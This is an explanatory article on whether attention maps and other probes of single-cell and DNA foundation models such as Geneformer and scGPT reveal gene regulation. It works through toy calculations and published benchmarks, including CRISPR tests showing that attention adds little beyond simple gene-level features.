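# Attention maps, embedding probes and text-based explanations of biological foundation models

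## What attention shows and what a causal explanation requires

Biological foundation models are large neural networks that researchers train on unlabelled biological data, such as gene-expression profiles, DNA, proteins or tissue images, and then reuse for many tasks. Most are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Two of the best known, Geneformer and scGPT, learn from single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts RNA copies of thousands of genes in each cell to show which genes the cell is using ("expressing") and how strongly. Biologists use the trained networks for tasks such as sorting cells into types or predicting how a cell would respond to the loss of a gene.

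These networks have tens or hundreds of millions of parameters, and nobody can read a biological mechanism directly from them. Researchers often examine attention weights instead, which set how much the model's representation of one gene draws on that of another. Some researchers interpret a high weight between two genes in many cells as regulation, meaning that one gene raises or lowers the other's expression. *Advancing bioinformatics with language models*, a review from July 2026, describes Geneformer and scGPT as using attention matrices to infer regulatory relationships, and several groups have published gene networks built this way. How well attention weights support this interpretation depends on what attention computes and what one means by a cause.

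### From cells and DNA to tokens

A transformer takes a list of tokens and represents each one as a vector. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. In most single-cell models, a token is one gene, as *Rethinking One Gene, One Token* (2026) notes, and the models differ mainly in how they encode the gene's expression level.

Geneformer represents gene expression by the order of the genes in its input. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which was trained on about 104 million human cells. The researchers divide each gene's expression in a cell by that gene's median non-zero value across the training corpus, then sort the genes from highest to lowest scaled value. Suppose a housekeeping gene (one that almost every cell expresses heavily) has an expression value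 of 90 in a cell and a median of 100, which gives a scaled value of 0.9. A transcription factor (a protein that binds DNA and turns other genes up or down) might have an expression value of only 4 but a median of 1, so its scaled value is 4 and it is placed ahead of the housekeeping gene. The input holds up to 4,096 genes from a vocabulary of 20,271, which is enough to include every detected gene in 93 per cent of the cells. During training, the researchers hide some of the genes and the network predicts which gene belongs in each gap.

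scGPT keeps an explicit value. Its input for each gene is the sum of two vectors, one for the gene's identity and one for its expression level, as the formula in *FLAG* (2026) shows. The level is a bin rather than a raw count. *GeneMamba* (2025) contrasts two ways of drawing the bins: an earlier model, scBERT, cuts the range of expression into equal intervals, while scGPT sets the intervals separately in each cell so that each holds an equal share of the expressed genes. The same count can therefore fall into different bins in two cells. scGPT also adds a special token whose vector summarises the cell, and it restricts which tokens may draw on which. According to *Cell-JEPA* (2026), a gene whose value the model must predict can attend to itself and to the genes with known values, but never to another hidden gene. A weight of zero between two hidden genes is thus a rule of the design and has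 no biological meaning.

DNA has no word boundaries, so a model's designer must choose how to split a sequence into tokens. DNABERT uses k-mers, which are stretches of a fixed length k. With k = 3, the sequence ATGCA contains ATG, TGC and GCA. DNABERT-2 uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single letters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, so its tokens vary in length. An attention weight in these models links two tokens, and each token may cover part of a functional site, several sites or none.

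### The attention formula

In an attention layer, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens: the higher it is, the better one token's query matches the other's key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and these shares are the attention weights. Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of the value vectors.

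An attention head is one such computation, with its own matrices. A layer runs several heads in parallel, and a model stacks many layers. Each layer adds its result to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. A small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, also adds its result to the vector. This vector accumulates additions from the model's input to its output, and researchers call it the residual stream.

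The arrangement makes attention maps harder to interpret than they look. With 4,096 genes, a single head in a single layer produces almost 17 million weights per cell, so anyone who wants a gene network has to compress them. *scPRINT*, a 2025 paper on a competing model, averaged all of Geneformer's heads within each cell and then averaged over cells, which leaves one edge score per pair of genes. The gene labels are also a problem, because after the first layer the vector at gene B's position already contains information from other genes, so a weight on "B" in a deep layer is a weight on a mixture.

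### A toy example

Take one head that is updating one token from three genes, A, B and C, and let the values be single numbers instead of vectors. The weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the values are 0, 5 and −2. The output is

0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.8

A would stand out most on a heatmap, but it adds nothing to the sum, while B adds 1.0 and C subtracts 0.2. The weights show how the head divides its attention, but not what information it takes from each input.

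A still affects the output, because it takes 70 per cent of the weight and leaves less for B and C. If we delete A and rescale the other two weights so that they add up to 1, they become 0.67 and 0.33. The output then rises to about 2.67, more than three times what it was.

| Gene | Weight | Value | Change in output if the gene's term becomes zero | Change if the gene goes and the other weights are rescaled |
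|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | +1.87 |
| B | 0.2 | 5 | −1.0 | −1.05 |
| C | 0.1 | −2 | +0.2 | +0.31 |

Zeroing the terms ranks the genes B, C, A by the size of the change. Deleting and rescaling ranks them A, B, C, which is the order on the heatmap. Both calculations are valid. Removing or neutralising part of a model to see what changes is called ablation, and an ablation result means little unless one knows what replaced the missing part. A full model offers further choices. One could drop gene A from the input altogether, but in Geneformer every gene below it would then move up a rank, and that shift would cause some of the effect.

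A model can also produce opposite outcomes with nearly equal attention weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a language model instructed not to use a certain word. When the pull towards the word was strongest, the share of attention on its mention in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model went on to use it and 0.012 when it did not. The paper calls attention a "routing" signal rather than a direct indicator of the information the model uses.

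### The debate over attention in language models

In 2019 researchers in language processing argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, wanted a faithful explanation, meaning one that identifies what actually produced the output. They worked mostly with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and here had a single attention layer on top. The weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the change in the prediction when the word is removed. On film reviews, the rank correlation with a measure based on gradients was about 0.37, where 1 would be full agreement. They could also change the weights drastically with little effect on the prediction. In one negative review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the predicted score at 0.01. Serrano and Smith (2019),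 in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, carried out the deletion from the toy example on trained classifiers. They set a weight to zero and rescaled the rest, because otherwise the output would shrink towards zero in a way that did not occur in training. In one of their main architectures, removing the most-attended sentence left the decision unchanged in more than 84 per cent of test documents on each of four datasets. Deleting items in order of attention usually changed a decision after fewer deletions than deleting them at random, but an order based on gradients often required even fewer.

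Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights one text at a time, separately from the parts of the network that compute them, and so had never shown that a trained model would produce the rival heatmaps. They trained models that matched the original predictions with quite different attention, but the rival weights usually worked poorly in a simpler classifier that looked at each word alone. On film reviews, this classifier reached an F1 score (1 is perfect) of 0.700 with the rival weights and 0.905 with the original ones. They also froze attention at equal weights for every word. The score barely changed on a news dataset, from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights could not explain the model's performance there, but it fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on hospital records of diabetes. They concluded that whether attention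 counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a faithful explanation, which reports what the model did, or a plausible one, which a reader finds convincing whether or not it is faithful. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) similarly found that the weights are informative only where the prediction depends on them. The same tests can be applied to Geneformer and scGPT, but these figures don't carry over because those models have many heads in many layers.

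### Causes in the model and causes in the cell

In explanations of biological models, the word "cause" tends to be used both for a component or input that changes the model's output when altered and for a gene or DNA element that changes the cell's biology when altered. Explaining how a classifier labels a film review involves only the first kind of cause.

The genes that affect a model's prediction may differ from those that control the predicted gene in the cell. Suppose a network predicts a hidden gene Y from a gene X because both are active in T cells. X then affects the prediction, but disabling X in a living T cell might not change Y. Conversely, a transcription factor may control Y in every cell but have no effect on the network's prediction, because sequencing often misses the factor's few RNA copies. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the model but wrong about the cell,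 and one that is merely plausible may be wrong about both. A famous regulator at the top of an attention map makes an explanation plausible, but is little evidence that it is right about either.

Ablation tests whether an attention head or input gene causally affects the model's output by altering the head or gene and measuring how the output changes. Damage to almost any part of a network can lower its performance, so the effect must be compared with that of altering similar parts picked at random. Evidence that a gene has a causal effect in the cell has to come from outside the model, normally from an experiment that alters the gene.

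Expression data alone can rarely show whether one gene regulates another. Suppose a sample is half T cells and half B cells, and genes X and Y are both at level 10 in every T cell and at 0 in every B cell. X and Y are perfectly correlated across the sample, but within either cell type, knowing the level of one doesn't help predict the other. X and Y would also be correlated if a third gene regulated both, or if Y regulated X rather than X regulating Y. Sequencing some cells more thoroughly than others adds further correlations.

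In *Molecular causality in the advent of foundation models*, Lobentanzer, Rodriguez-Mier and colleagues (2024) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, whose three rungs are observation, intervention and counterfactual. Their examples concern RAF, MEK and ERK, proteins that activate one another in a chain. An observation might show that RAF and MEK activity rise and fall together, while an intervention might show that disabling RAF lowers ERK activity. A counterfactual question is whether blocking RAF would still have lowered ERK activity if the culture medium had contained a growth factor. Biologists mostly want answers on the upper two rungs, but most of their data are observational. Lobentanzer and colleagues consider moving up the ladder without experiments a major challenge, and perhaps impossible for some systems. Geneformer and scGPT are trained almost entirely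 on observational data. Training them to fill in a hidden gene rewards the use of any gene that predicts it well, whether that gene regulates the hidden one, is regulated by it, or merely varies with it. A network could learn real regulation because regulators help to predict their targets, but the training does not reward it for distinguishing regulators from other predictors.

### Perturb-seq, TRRUST and AUROC

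The main source of interventional data is Perturb-seq. Experimenters deliver a pool of CRISPR guides to a dish of cells, and each guide directs the CRISPR machinery to disable or turn down one gene. They then sequence the cells individually to identify the guide each one received and measure its gene expression. Comparing cells that carry a guide against gene X with cells that carry a harmless control guide shows which other genes change expression when X is disabled or turned down. The largest such dataset in one recent inventory has about 2.5 million cells and more than 2,000 perturbations.

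A shift of this kind is good evidence that X is a cause in that type of cell, under those conditions. On its own, it doesn't show that X acts on Z directly, because disabling X would also change Z if X controlled W and W controlled Z. Genes can also fail to respond because the guide worked poorly or another gene took over X's role.

Another benchmark is TRRUST, a curated database of links between human and mouse transcription factors and their targets, drawn from the published literature. Agreement with TRRUST shows that a method recovers known biology. But a pair may be missing because nobody has studied it, and a listed link may not be active in the cells being analyzed. Recovering recorded links is a separate task from predicting the effects of an intervention, and *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (2026), which tests attention scores against CRISPR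 data, treats the two separately.

Results on both tasks are usually reported as an AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true links have edge scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true link scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a true and a false link, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

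A score with a high AUROC can still produce a poor list of candidates, because true links are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million gene pairs are real, and a cut-off keeps 80 per cent of the real pairs and 5 per cent of the others. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96. The list would contain 800 real links and 49,950 false ones, or about one real link in every 63. An AUROC also doesn't show why a score ranks pairs well. If strongly expressed genes are more likely both to respond to a perturbation and to receive high attention, the attention score will rank pairs well even if it contains no information specific to each pair. Ruling this out requires a matched control, a comparison that shares the suspected confounder (here, expression level) but lacks the claimed signal.

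### The claim for text and agents

Given these difficulties, some researchers hope that models tied to language will produce better explanations of their own behavior, partly because these models can use ontologies, which are structured vocabularies with defined relations between terms. For example, the Cell Ontology records that a T cell is a kind of lymphocyte, and the Gene Ontology provides terms for what gene products do and where in the cell they do it. A vector labeled with such a term is easier to discuss than an unlabeled one, but the label alone doesn't show that the model used the property it names.

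*LLM4Cell* (Dip, Zafor and colleagues, 2025) states as a finding the hope that text-based methods make models easier to interpret. The survey covers 58 models for single-cell biology and rates them on ten dimensions, including explainability. According to Section 6.7, most foundation models still rely on attention visualisation, "providing limited causal transparency". The survey reports that text-bridge models, which link representations of genes or cells to written descriptions or ontology terms, improve interpretability, and gives GenePT, CellLM and Cell2Text as examples. It adds that agents, which are language models that plan steps, call tools and report in words, extend this through "natural-language reasoning and tool explanations", with scAgent as the example.

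The criticism of attention is consistent with everything above, although "causal transparency" could refer to the model or to the cell, and the evidence for the two is different. The praise for text and agents has less support. Dip and colleagues ran no tests of their own. They say each score reflects published evidence of performance or "explicit design alignment", so a model can get credit for what its designers intended it to do. They also acknowledge that the ratings capture qualitative trends and are not standardised rankings.

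The examples are also questionable. Section 6.7 says that all three text-bridge models link embeddings to ontology terms, but the survey's comparison table describes CellLM as learning from expression data alone, and GenePT as using a language model's embeddings of text about genes. Only the entry for Cell2Text mentions an ontology. The survey gives agents its highest marks for explainability, but says in the same passage that they "lack standardized evaluation of reasoning fidelity", so there was no common way to check whether an agent's stated reasons were the ones that produced its answer.

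## Gene networks read from attention in scBERT, Geneformer and scGPT

The papers that introduced scBERT (2022), Geneformer (2023) and scGPT (preprint 2023, journal article 2024) already included biological interpretations of attention weights. The models' developers analyzed attention in quite different ways, and only the scGPT analysis produced links between particular genes.

### scBERT's ranking of genes

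scBERT assigns cells to types. To see which genes mattered for a given type, its developers averaged the attention matrices of all heads and layers into one matrix and then added up each column. A row of this matrix holds the attention that one gene gives to every gene, and a column holds the attention that one gene receives. Suppose the matrix covers three genes, and they give gene B weights of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. B's total is 2.1. Every row adds up to 1, so the three totals must add up to 3 and an average gene scores 1, which makes B prominent.

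The developers compared these totals between cell types. In pancreas data, the genes with high totals included LOXL4 in alpha cells and ADCYAP1 in beta cells, both known markers (genes whose expression helps to identify a cell type). Two of the developers, Fan Yang and Jianhua Yao, told Hao, Wei and colleagues for *Current opinions on large cellular models* (2024) that scBERT could also identify new markers.

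The evidence for scBERT's gene ranking is its overlap with published markers and with genes that one cell type expresses more strongly than the others. A standard statistical test on the expression data finds the latter genes without a neural network. Summing the columns of the attention matrix also discards which genes attended to a given gene, so scBERT's analysis ranks genes but does not link them into a network.

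### Geneformer's attention heads

The first version of Geneformer had six layers with four attention heads each. Christina Theodoris and colleagues examined the 24 heads separately instead of averaging them, and found that some gave significantly more attention to transcription factors than to other genes. They also examined a network of genes that depends on NOTCH1, a gene involved in heart valve disease, in cells from the lining of the aorta. Some heads gave more attention to the network's central genes than to its peripheral ones.

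The model was trained without labels showing which genes were transcription factors or which were central, so its developers write on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that training led to "encoding network hierarchy in the attention weights". Their evidence is that the attention weights agree with a list of transcription factors and a network that biologists had already mapped. This evidence concerns groups of genes, so a head could give every transcription factor a high weight in every cell and still contain no information about which genes each factor controls.

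Another possible explanation is Geneformer's input format. The median scaling that Chen and colleagues describe moves strongly expressed transcription factors up the ranked list of genes, so a head that attends more to top-ranked genes would attend more to many of these factors, regardless of their function. Comparing transcription factors with other genes at the same rank would distinguish the two explanations.

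### scGPT's comparison of control and perturbed cells

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023) used scGPT to look for the genes that a particular transcription factor influences. Their data came from a Perturb-seq experiment that reduced the expression of 87 genes, one at a time, in leukemia cells. For a chosen factor, they ran control and perturbed cells through the model and extracted an attention map for each condition.

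They then replaced the weights with ranks, first within each row and then within each column. The row ranks put every attending gene on the same scale, whether its attention is concentrated or spread out. The column ranks adjust for how much attention each gene receives overall. If nearly every gene attends strongly to gene A, only those that attend to it more than others do will rank highly. From the ranked maps, Cui and colleagues picked the genes most influenced by the factor in control cells, in perturbed cells, and in the difference between the two.

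All of the top 20 genes for the factor DDIT3, and 19 of the top 20 for BHLHE40, were listed as targets of those factors in ChIP-Atlas, a database of experiments that locate where proteins bind to DNA. These matches are weaker evidence if the database lists most genes as targets of each factor. If it listed half of all genes, 20 randomly chosen genes would all match about once in a million draws. At 90 per cent, they would all match about once in eight draws, and at 95 per cent, more than once in three. Pooled binding data can produce long target lists, and the results section gives no hit rate for randomly chosen genes. Binding near a gene also doesn't show that the protein changes the gene's expression.

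Cui and colleagues also looked for pathways among the 100 genes most influenced by DDIT3. In the perturbed cells they found the ATF6 pathway, part of the unfolded protein response, a cell's reaction to a build-up of misfolded proteins. This is biologically plausible for DDIT3, but the experimenters had designed the dataset to study this response, so genes from the pathway were likely to be among those that varied most between the cells.

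The perturbed cells enter scGPT with the expression levels that experimenters measured after turning DDIT3 down, so attention may change between the two conditions because expression changed. The natural comparison would be a list of the genes whose expression shifted most. In later tests against CRISPR data, attention scores added no predictive value to simple gene-level measures. Although the data came from a laboratory intervention, the evidence for the targets selected with scGPT is their overlap with databases.

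*MultiFlow* presents a model that predicts how cells respond to perturbations, and also checks the network comparison against measured expression. It compares networks from control cells with networks from developing red blood cells in which the transcription factor GATA1 was knocked out, and scores how much each gene contributed to the model's output in each condition. Of the 403 genes that scored higher in the knockout condition, 110 had lower measured expression in the knockout cells, nearly twice the expected number. Of the 301 genes that scored higher in the control condition, only 8 had lower expression in the knockout cells. This ties the scores to a measured effect, but some agreement was to be expected because the model had trained on this perturbation and received the knockout cells as input.

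Cui and colleagues based part of scGPT's network analysis on gene embeddings instead of attention. They linked genes with similar embeddings, and the resulting network separated two classes of HLA genes, which help the immune system recognise infected cells. In a dataset of immune cells, they compared gene groups from the embeddings with groups from an ordinary co-expression network, which links genes whose levels rise and fall together. Both methods found 15 pathways from the Reactome database, and the embeddings alone found another 22, 14 of them related to immunity. This evidence is again overlap with a database, though with a useful baseline, and it supports the embeddings rather than the attention maps.

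### From attention weights to a list of links

The details differ from one model to another, but extracting a gene network from attention generally involves five steps.

1. Recover the matrix for each head in each cell. Many models never store it. scGPT uses FlashAttention, which computes a layer's output in small blocks to save memory, and scBERT uses an approximation that avoids building the matrix. The analyst can recompute the weights from the queries and keys. Another option is to replace the value vectors with an identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), because the layer's output is then the attention matrix itself.
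2. Combine the heads. One can average all of them, average those in the last layer, or select a few.
3. Map the positions back to genes. The twelfth position in Geneformer's input may be an immune gene in one cell and a muscle gene in the next, so the weights have to move into a common table with one row and one column per gene.
4. Average over cells. If two genes occur together in 10 cells out of 100, with a weight of 0.5 each time, their average is 0.5 over the cells that contain both but 0.05 over all cells. The first choice favours rare pairs and the second favours common ones.
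5. Keep the strongest links, either by setting a minimum weight or by taking a fixed number per gene.

A fixed minimum weight in the last step is stricter for longer inputs, because attention is spread over more genes. *Transcriptome Transformer*, which predicts patients' survival from gene expression and clinical data, draws a link wherever the weight in a head exceeds 0.01 and then combines the networks of all heads. With 50 genes, uniform attention would give every pair a weight of 0.02, so this rule would link every pair. With 4,096 genes, uniform attention would give each pair about 0.0002, and the rule would keep only weights more than about 40 times as high.

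The choice of heads can change the network completely. Suppose a model has two heads with the following attention weights, averaged over cells, for a transcription factor R and two other genes, S and T. Each gene's remaining attention goes to itself.

| Link | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| S attends to R | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| S attends to T | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| T attends to R | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
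| T attends to S | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

With a minimum weight of 0.45, head 1 links only R and S, which an analyst might report as R regulating S. Head 2 links only S and T, in both directions. The average of the two heads keeps only the link from S to T, so the transcription factor R drops out even though head 1 gave its link a weight of 0.70. If a link has to reach the minimum in only one head, the network contains all three links. Lowering the minimum to 0.35 gives the same three links in the average. All of these networks come from the same cells and the same trained model.

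*Single-cell foundation models*, a 2025 review, describes each attention head as learning a specific kind of relationship and suggests that some heads may focus on regulatory links. If so, averaging all heads would dilute the signal from the useful ones. The usual way to find a regulatory head is to check which heads agree with known regulatory links, so the analyst must already know some of the regulation.

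### scPRINT

*scPRINT* was built to infer gene networks and trained on more than 50 million cells. Geneformer learns by filling in hidden genes, whereas scPRINT learns to reconstruct a full expression profile from one whose RNA counts have been deliberately reduced. The rationale is that a good network of gene interactions should help to remove noise. The model also learns to compress a cell into an embedding and rebuild its expression from it, and to predict labels such as cell type and disease.

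scPRINT receives more than expression data. It represents each gene's identity by an embedding of the protein that the gene encodes, taken from the protein model ESM2, and it receives the gene's location in the genome. The developers chose these inputs because related proteins may interact and neighbouring genes often share regulatory DNA. This may well improve the networks. It also means that a correct link could come from protein similarity or location, with little contribution from the cells under study.

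One of their tests used 1,000 cells simulated from the links in RegNetwork, a database of gene regulation, to see whether each method could recover those links. Only scPRINT recovered meaningful connections. The developers suggest that it had learned common gene connections in training that are also in RegNetwork. If so, it predicted the links from the identities of the genes rather than inferring them from the simulated cells. Shuffling the gene names would be a simple check, since a method that relies on the cells alone would do equally well afterwards.

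The main benchmark used real cells of 26 types from kidney, retina and colon. For each type, the developers gave every method the same 1,024 cells and 5,000 genes. They compared scPRINT with Geneformer, scGPT, DeepSEM (a smaller neural network that learns a gene network as part of its weights) and GENIE3, an established method that looks, for each gene, for the set of other genes that best predicts it.

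They scored the networks against several references:

- OmniPath contains about 90,000 curated links, mostly from the literature. Performance on it varied greatly between cell types and datasets. Its links also apply to no cell type in particular, so a method earns nothing for finding a link that exists only in, say, the retina.
- ENCODE provides targets for transcription factors. The developers tested whether a factor's strongest connections in each network contained more of its ENCODE targets than expected.
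- Lists of marker genes for each cell type served to test whether a network gave prominence to genes typical of that type.

They also used cell-type-specific networks from other kinds of sequencing experiments. scPRINT outperformed the other methods on most of the benchmarks.

Part of the scoring uses the early precision ratio, which is the share of correct links among a method's top predictions divided by the share expected from random guessing. The ratio can be high even when most of the predictions are wrong. With 5,000 genes there are about 25 million ordered pairs. Even if all 90,000 OmniPath links fell among those genes, only 0.36 per cent of the pairs would be recorded links, so a method five times better than chance would be scored as correct on 1.8 per cent of its top predictions. As with TRRUST, some of the other 98.2 per cent could be real links that are missing from the database.

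The benchmark is also weaker evidence about scGPT and Geneformer than the ranking suggests. Most of the datasets contained no perturbations, so *scPRINT* left out scGPT's comparison with control cells and averaged the heads of its last layer over all cells. For Geneformer, it averaged all heads, which mixed the few that Theodoris and colleagues had singled out with the rest. A low score for either model is therefore evidence against these extraction methods, but the original claims remain largely untested. *scPRINT* also could not establish whether scGPT or Geneformer had seen the test datasets in training, which might have raised their scores.

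One version of scPRINT uses selected heads instead of averaging them all. To choose them, the developers fitted a linear classifier to half of the OmniPath links, using only the first cell type in each dataset. They kept the combination of heads that predicted those links best and used it for all the other cell types. Holding back the other half of the links prevents the most obvious kind of circularity. However, if the same well-studied regulators appear in both halves, heads that favour those regulators will score well on the held-back links even if they don't distinguish one regulator's targets from another's. Most of the evidence for scPRINT, including the simulation, is agreement with databases; only the comparison with networks from other sequencing experiments draws on laboratory measurements.

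### In silico deletion and the heart-cell experiments

Geneformer's developers also used in silico deletion, which doesn't involve reading attention weights. They remove a gene from a cell's ranked list, run the shortened list through the network and measure the shift in the embedding of the whole cell or in those of the remaining genes.

The measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors a and b:

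cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|)

Suppose a cell's embedding is (3, 4) before one gene is deleted and (4, 3) afterwards. The dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If deleting another gene gives 0.99, the first gene matters more to how the model represents this cell. Repeating the calculation for every gene in many cells produces a ranking of genes.

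Deleting a gene from the input list is an intervention on the model, so unlike an attention weight, it measures the gene's effect on the output through all layers and heads together. That effect is causal within the model, although the deletion also moves every lower-ranked gene up a place. When a living cell loses a transcription factor, the expression of other genes changes over hours or days, whereas the model receives the original list with one entry missing. Genes that sequencing failed to detect in a cell can't be deleted from its list, and a gene's frequency across cells affects how large its shift appears.

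As a first check, Theodoris and colleagues deleted GATA4, a transcription factor whose mutations cause congenital heart disease, from the model's input for heart muscle cells. The embeddings of its known direct targets moved more than those of its indirect targets. This test compares the effect of an intervention on the model with existing knowledge, and unlike the result on attention heads, it concerns the regulatory links of one particular transcription factor.

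They then searched for genes whose deletion strongly affected the representation of heart muscle cells (cardiomyocytes), and found the transcription factor TEAD4, which nobody had linked to the function of these cells. When they knocked the gene out in human cardiomyocytes grown from stem cells, the resulting tissue contracted with less force. Theodoris told Hao and colleagues that it was exciting to find a new regulator "despite decades of prior research on cardiomyocytes".

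In a second search, the team looked for treatments. They fine-tuned Geneformer on cells from healthy hearts and from patients with cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. They then tested which input changes would move a diseased cell's embedding towards the healthy ones. According to Geneformer's documentation, targeting some of the candidates significantly improved contraction in a stem-cell model of the disease.

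These laboratory experiments show that the tested genes have causal effects in the cell. The evidence for TEAD4 is much stronger than a match in ChIP-Atlas, but it concerns the force of contraction and doesn't identify the genes that TEAD4 regulates. The experiments also can't validate a network read from attention, because the candidates came from altered inputs, although the documentation mentions the attention weights and the heart-cell experiments within a few sentences of each other. A few confirmed genes aren't enough to estimate how often the method is right. Many genes affect contraction when a heart muscle cell loses them, so estimating the benefit of the ranking would require knocking out a sample of low-ranked genes as well and counting how many of those knockouts weaken the tissue.

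## Testing attention-derived gene links against CRISPR experiments

Most of the evidence for gene networks inferred from attention is their agreement with databases. In *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (BMC Genomics, July 2026), Ihor Kendiukhov of the University of Tübingen compared attention scores with the measured effects of CRISPR perturbations.

The paper separates two tasks. The first is to recover curated regulatory links, mainly those in TRRUST, from attention scores. The second is to use the scores between one gene and all others to predict which genes change expression when experimenters perturb that gene. A score can do well on one task and badly on the other, because some real targets barely respond to a perturbation and many genes that respond are not direct targets. A score that is high for genes whose expression changes easily would predict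 the changes well without identifying any regulation.

### Predicting which genes change

The main data come from a Perturb-seq experiment with more than 640,000 cells of K562, a leukemia cell line. The experimenters targeted 2,024 genes, one at a time, with CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), which reduces a gene's activity without cutting the DNA.

Kendiukhov ran 2,000 unperturbed control cells through a version of Geneformer with 316 million parameters and 18 layers of 18 heads each. He averaged the attention weights over the heads of layer 13 and then over cells, which gave one edge score per ordered pair of genes. He chose layer 13 beforehand because it matched TRRUST best in a separate set of brain cells. For each perturbed gene, he ranked 1,999 other genes by their edge scores and calculated the AUROC for separating genes that changed from those that did not. A gene counted as changed if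 the difference passed a statistical test and exceeded 0.5 on a log scale. He could evaluate 280 perturbations this way. He gave the model no information about the outcome, whereas scGPT's developers extracted attention from perturbed cells as well.

Geneformer's attention weights had an average AUROC of 0.704, almost the same as the 0.703 for the rank correlation between two genes' expression levels in the same control cells. That correlation can be computed from 2,000 cells, whereas Geneformer was trained on tens of millions. The variance of the candidate gene's expression scored much higher than either, at 0.881.

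Ranking the candidate genes by variance gives the same order for every perturbation, because variance doesn't depend on which gene the experimenters turned down. Variance predicts well largely because some changes are easier to detect than others. The K562 experiment has about 300 cells per perturbation. If a gene averages five detected RNA copies per cell, the total is 1,500, and a fall to 750 is easy to detect. If it averages 0.01 copies per cell, the total is about three, and a halving can't be distinguished from chance. A gene's variance also reflects how readily its expression changes. Genes involved in stress or growth vary between untreated cells and tend to shift after many different perturbations, while a gene with nearly constant expression seldom crosses the threshold of 0.5.

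Attention could still contain some information that variance lacks. To test this, Kendiukhov pooled all 559,720 pairs of a perturbed gene and a candidate gene, 2.8 per cent of which showed a change. He trained logistic regressions on some perturbations and tested them on others. The gene-level features were variance, mean expression and dropout rate (the share of cells in which sequencing detects none of the gene's RNA). Together they reached an AUROC of 0.895. Adding attention lowered this by 0.0004, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002. With so many pairs, the test had a more than 99 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.005. Decision-tree models gave much the same result, as did splits that kept some candidate genes out of the training data.

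| Score | AUROC in K562 | AUROC in RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (layer 13 in K562, layer 15 in RPE1) | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Dropout rate | 0.81 | 0.797 |
| Mean expression | 0.84 | 0.851 |
| Variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene-level features | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The comparison in RPE1, a line of retinal cells, covers 1,167 perturbations. Attention scored 0.089 higher than correlation, but it again added almost nothing to the gene-level features. It probably scored higher because high attention goes to easily altered genes more consistently than high correlation does, not because Geneformer learned regulation that correlation misses. Comparing only the two kinds of edge score, as most benchmarks do, would not have revealed this.

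In another K562 dataset, attention did worse than correlation, with an AUROC of 0.55 against 0.65 over 77 perturbations. Kendiukhov labels these data CRISPRa, a method that raises gene expression, and concludes that how attention compares with correlation depends partly on the type of perturbation. However, the data, which scGPT's developers also used, come from a 2016 experiment on the unfolded protein response. That experiment used CRISPRi, which lowers gene expression, so the label appears to be a mistake. If so, the result shows that the comparison can change between two CRISPRi experiments in the same cell line, and it provides no evidence about raising gene expression.

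A further check suggests that attention may still carry a weak signal. Kendiukhov matched each changed gene in K562 with five unchanged genes of similar mean expression, variance and dropout rate. The AUROC for attention fell to 0.609, and adding attention to the gene-level features again did not improve prediction. These results are hard to reconcile, because close matching leaves the gene-level features little predictive power, so adding attention with an AUROC of 0.609 should help. One possible reason is that 0.609 is an average over separate rankings for each perturbation, whereas a regression that pools the perturbations works well only if attention scores are on the same scale across them. In RPE1, the AUROC for attention after matching was lower, at 0.568.

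The choice of perturbed genes also limits the conclusion. Only 14 of the 280 were transcription factors, according to the statistical tables in Kendiukhov's *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), the February preprint of the same study. The gene-level features did about equally well for transcription factors and other genes, but 14 genes are a small sample for a claim about gene regulation. Most of the perturbed genes don't regulate others by binding to their DNA, so there may be few direct links to detect.

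The AUROCs in these tests measure how well Geneformer's attention weights rank genes. Geneformer made no predictions about perturbations in any of the tests. A model with uninformative attention weights could still predict perturbations accurately, because its output also depends on the value vectors and the feed-forward networks.

### A simulation with planted links

Attention might also appear to add nothing because the test is too insensitive. Kendiukhov acknowledged in the preprint that he had no decisive check for this, and he added one in the published paper. He simulated 5,000 control cells and 20 perturbations, with 300 genes that included 20 transcription factors, each directly controlling six to eight targets. He then ran the same comparison, with and without scores for pairs of genes. The pair scores raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52, depending on the strength of the direct and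 indirect effects. When he shuffled the labels marking the true targets, the change was between −0.04 and +0.06.

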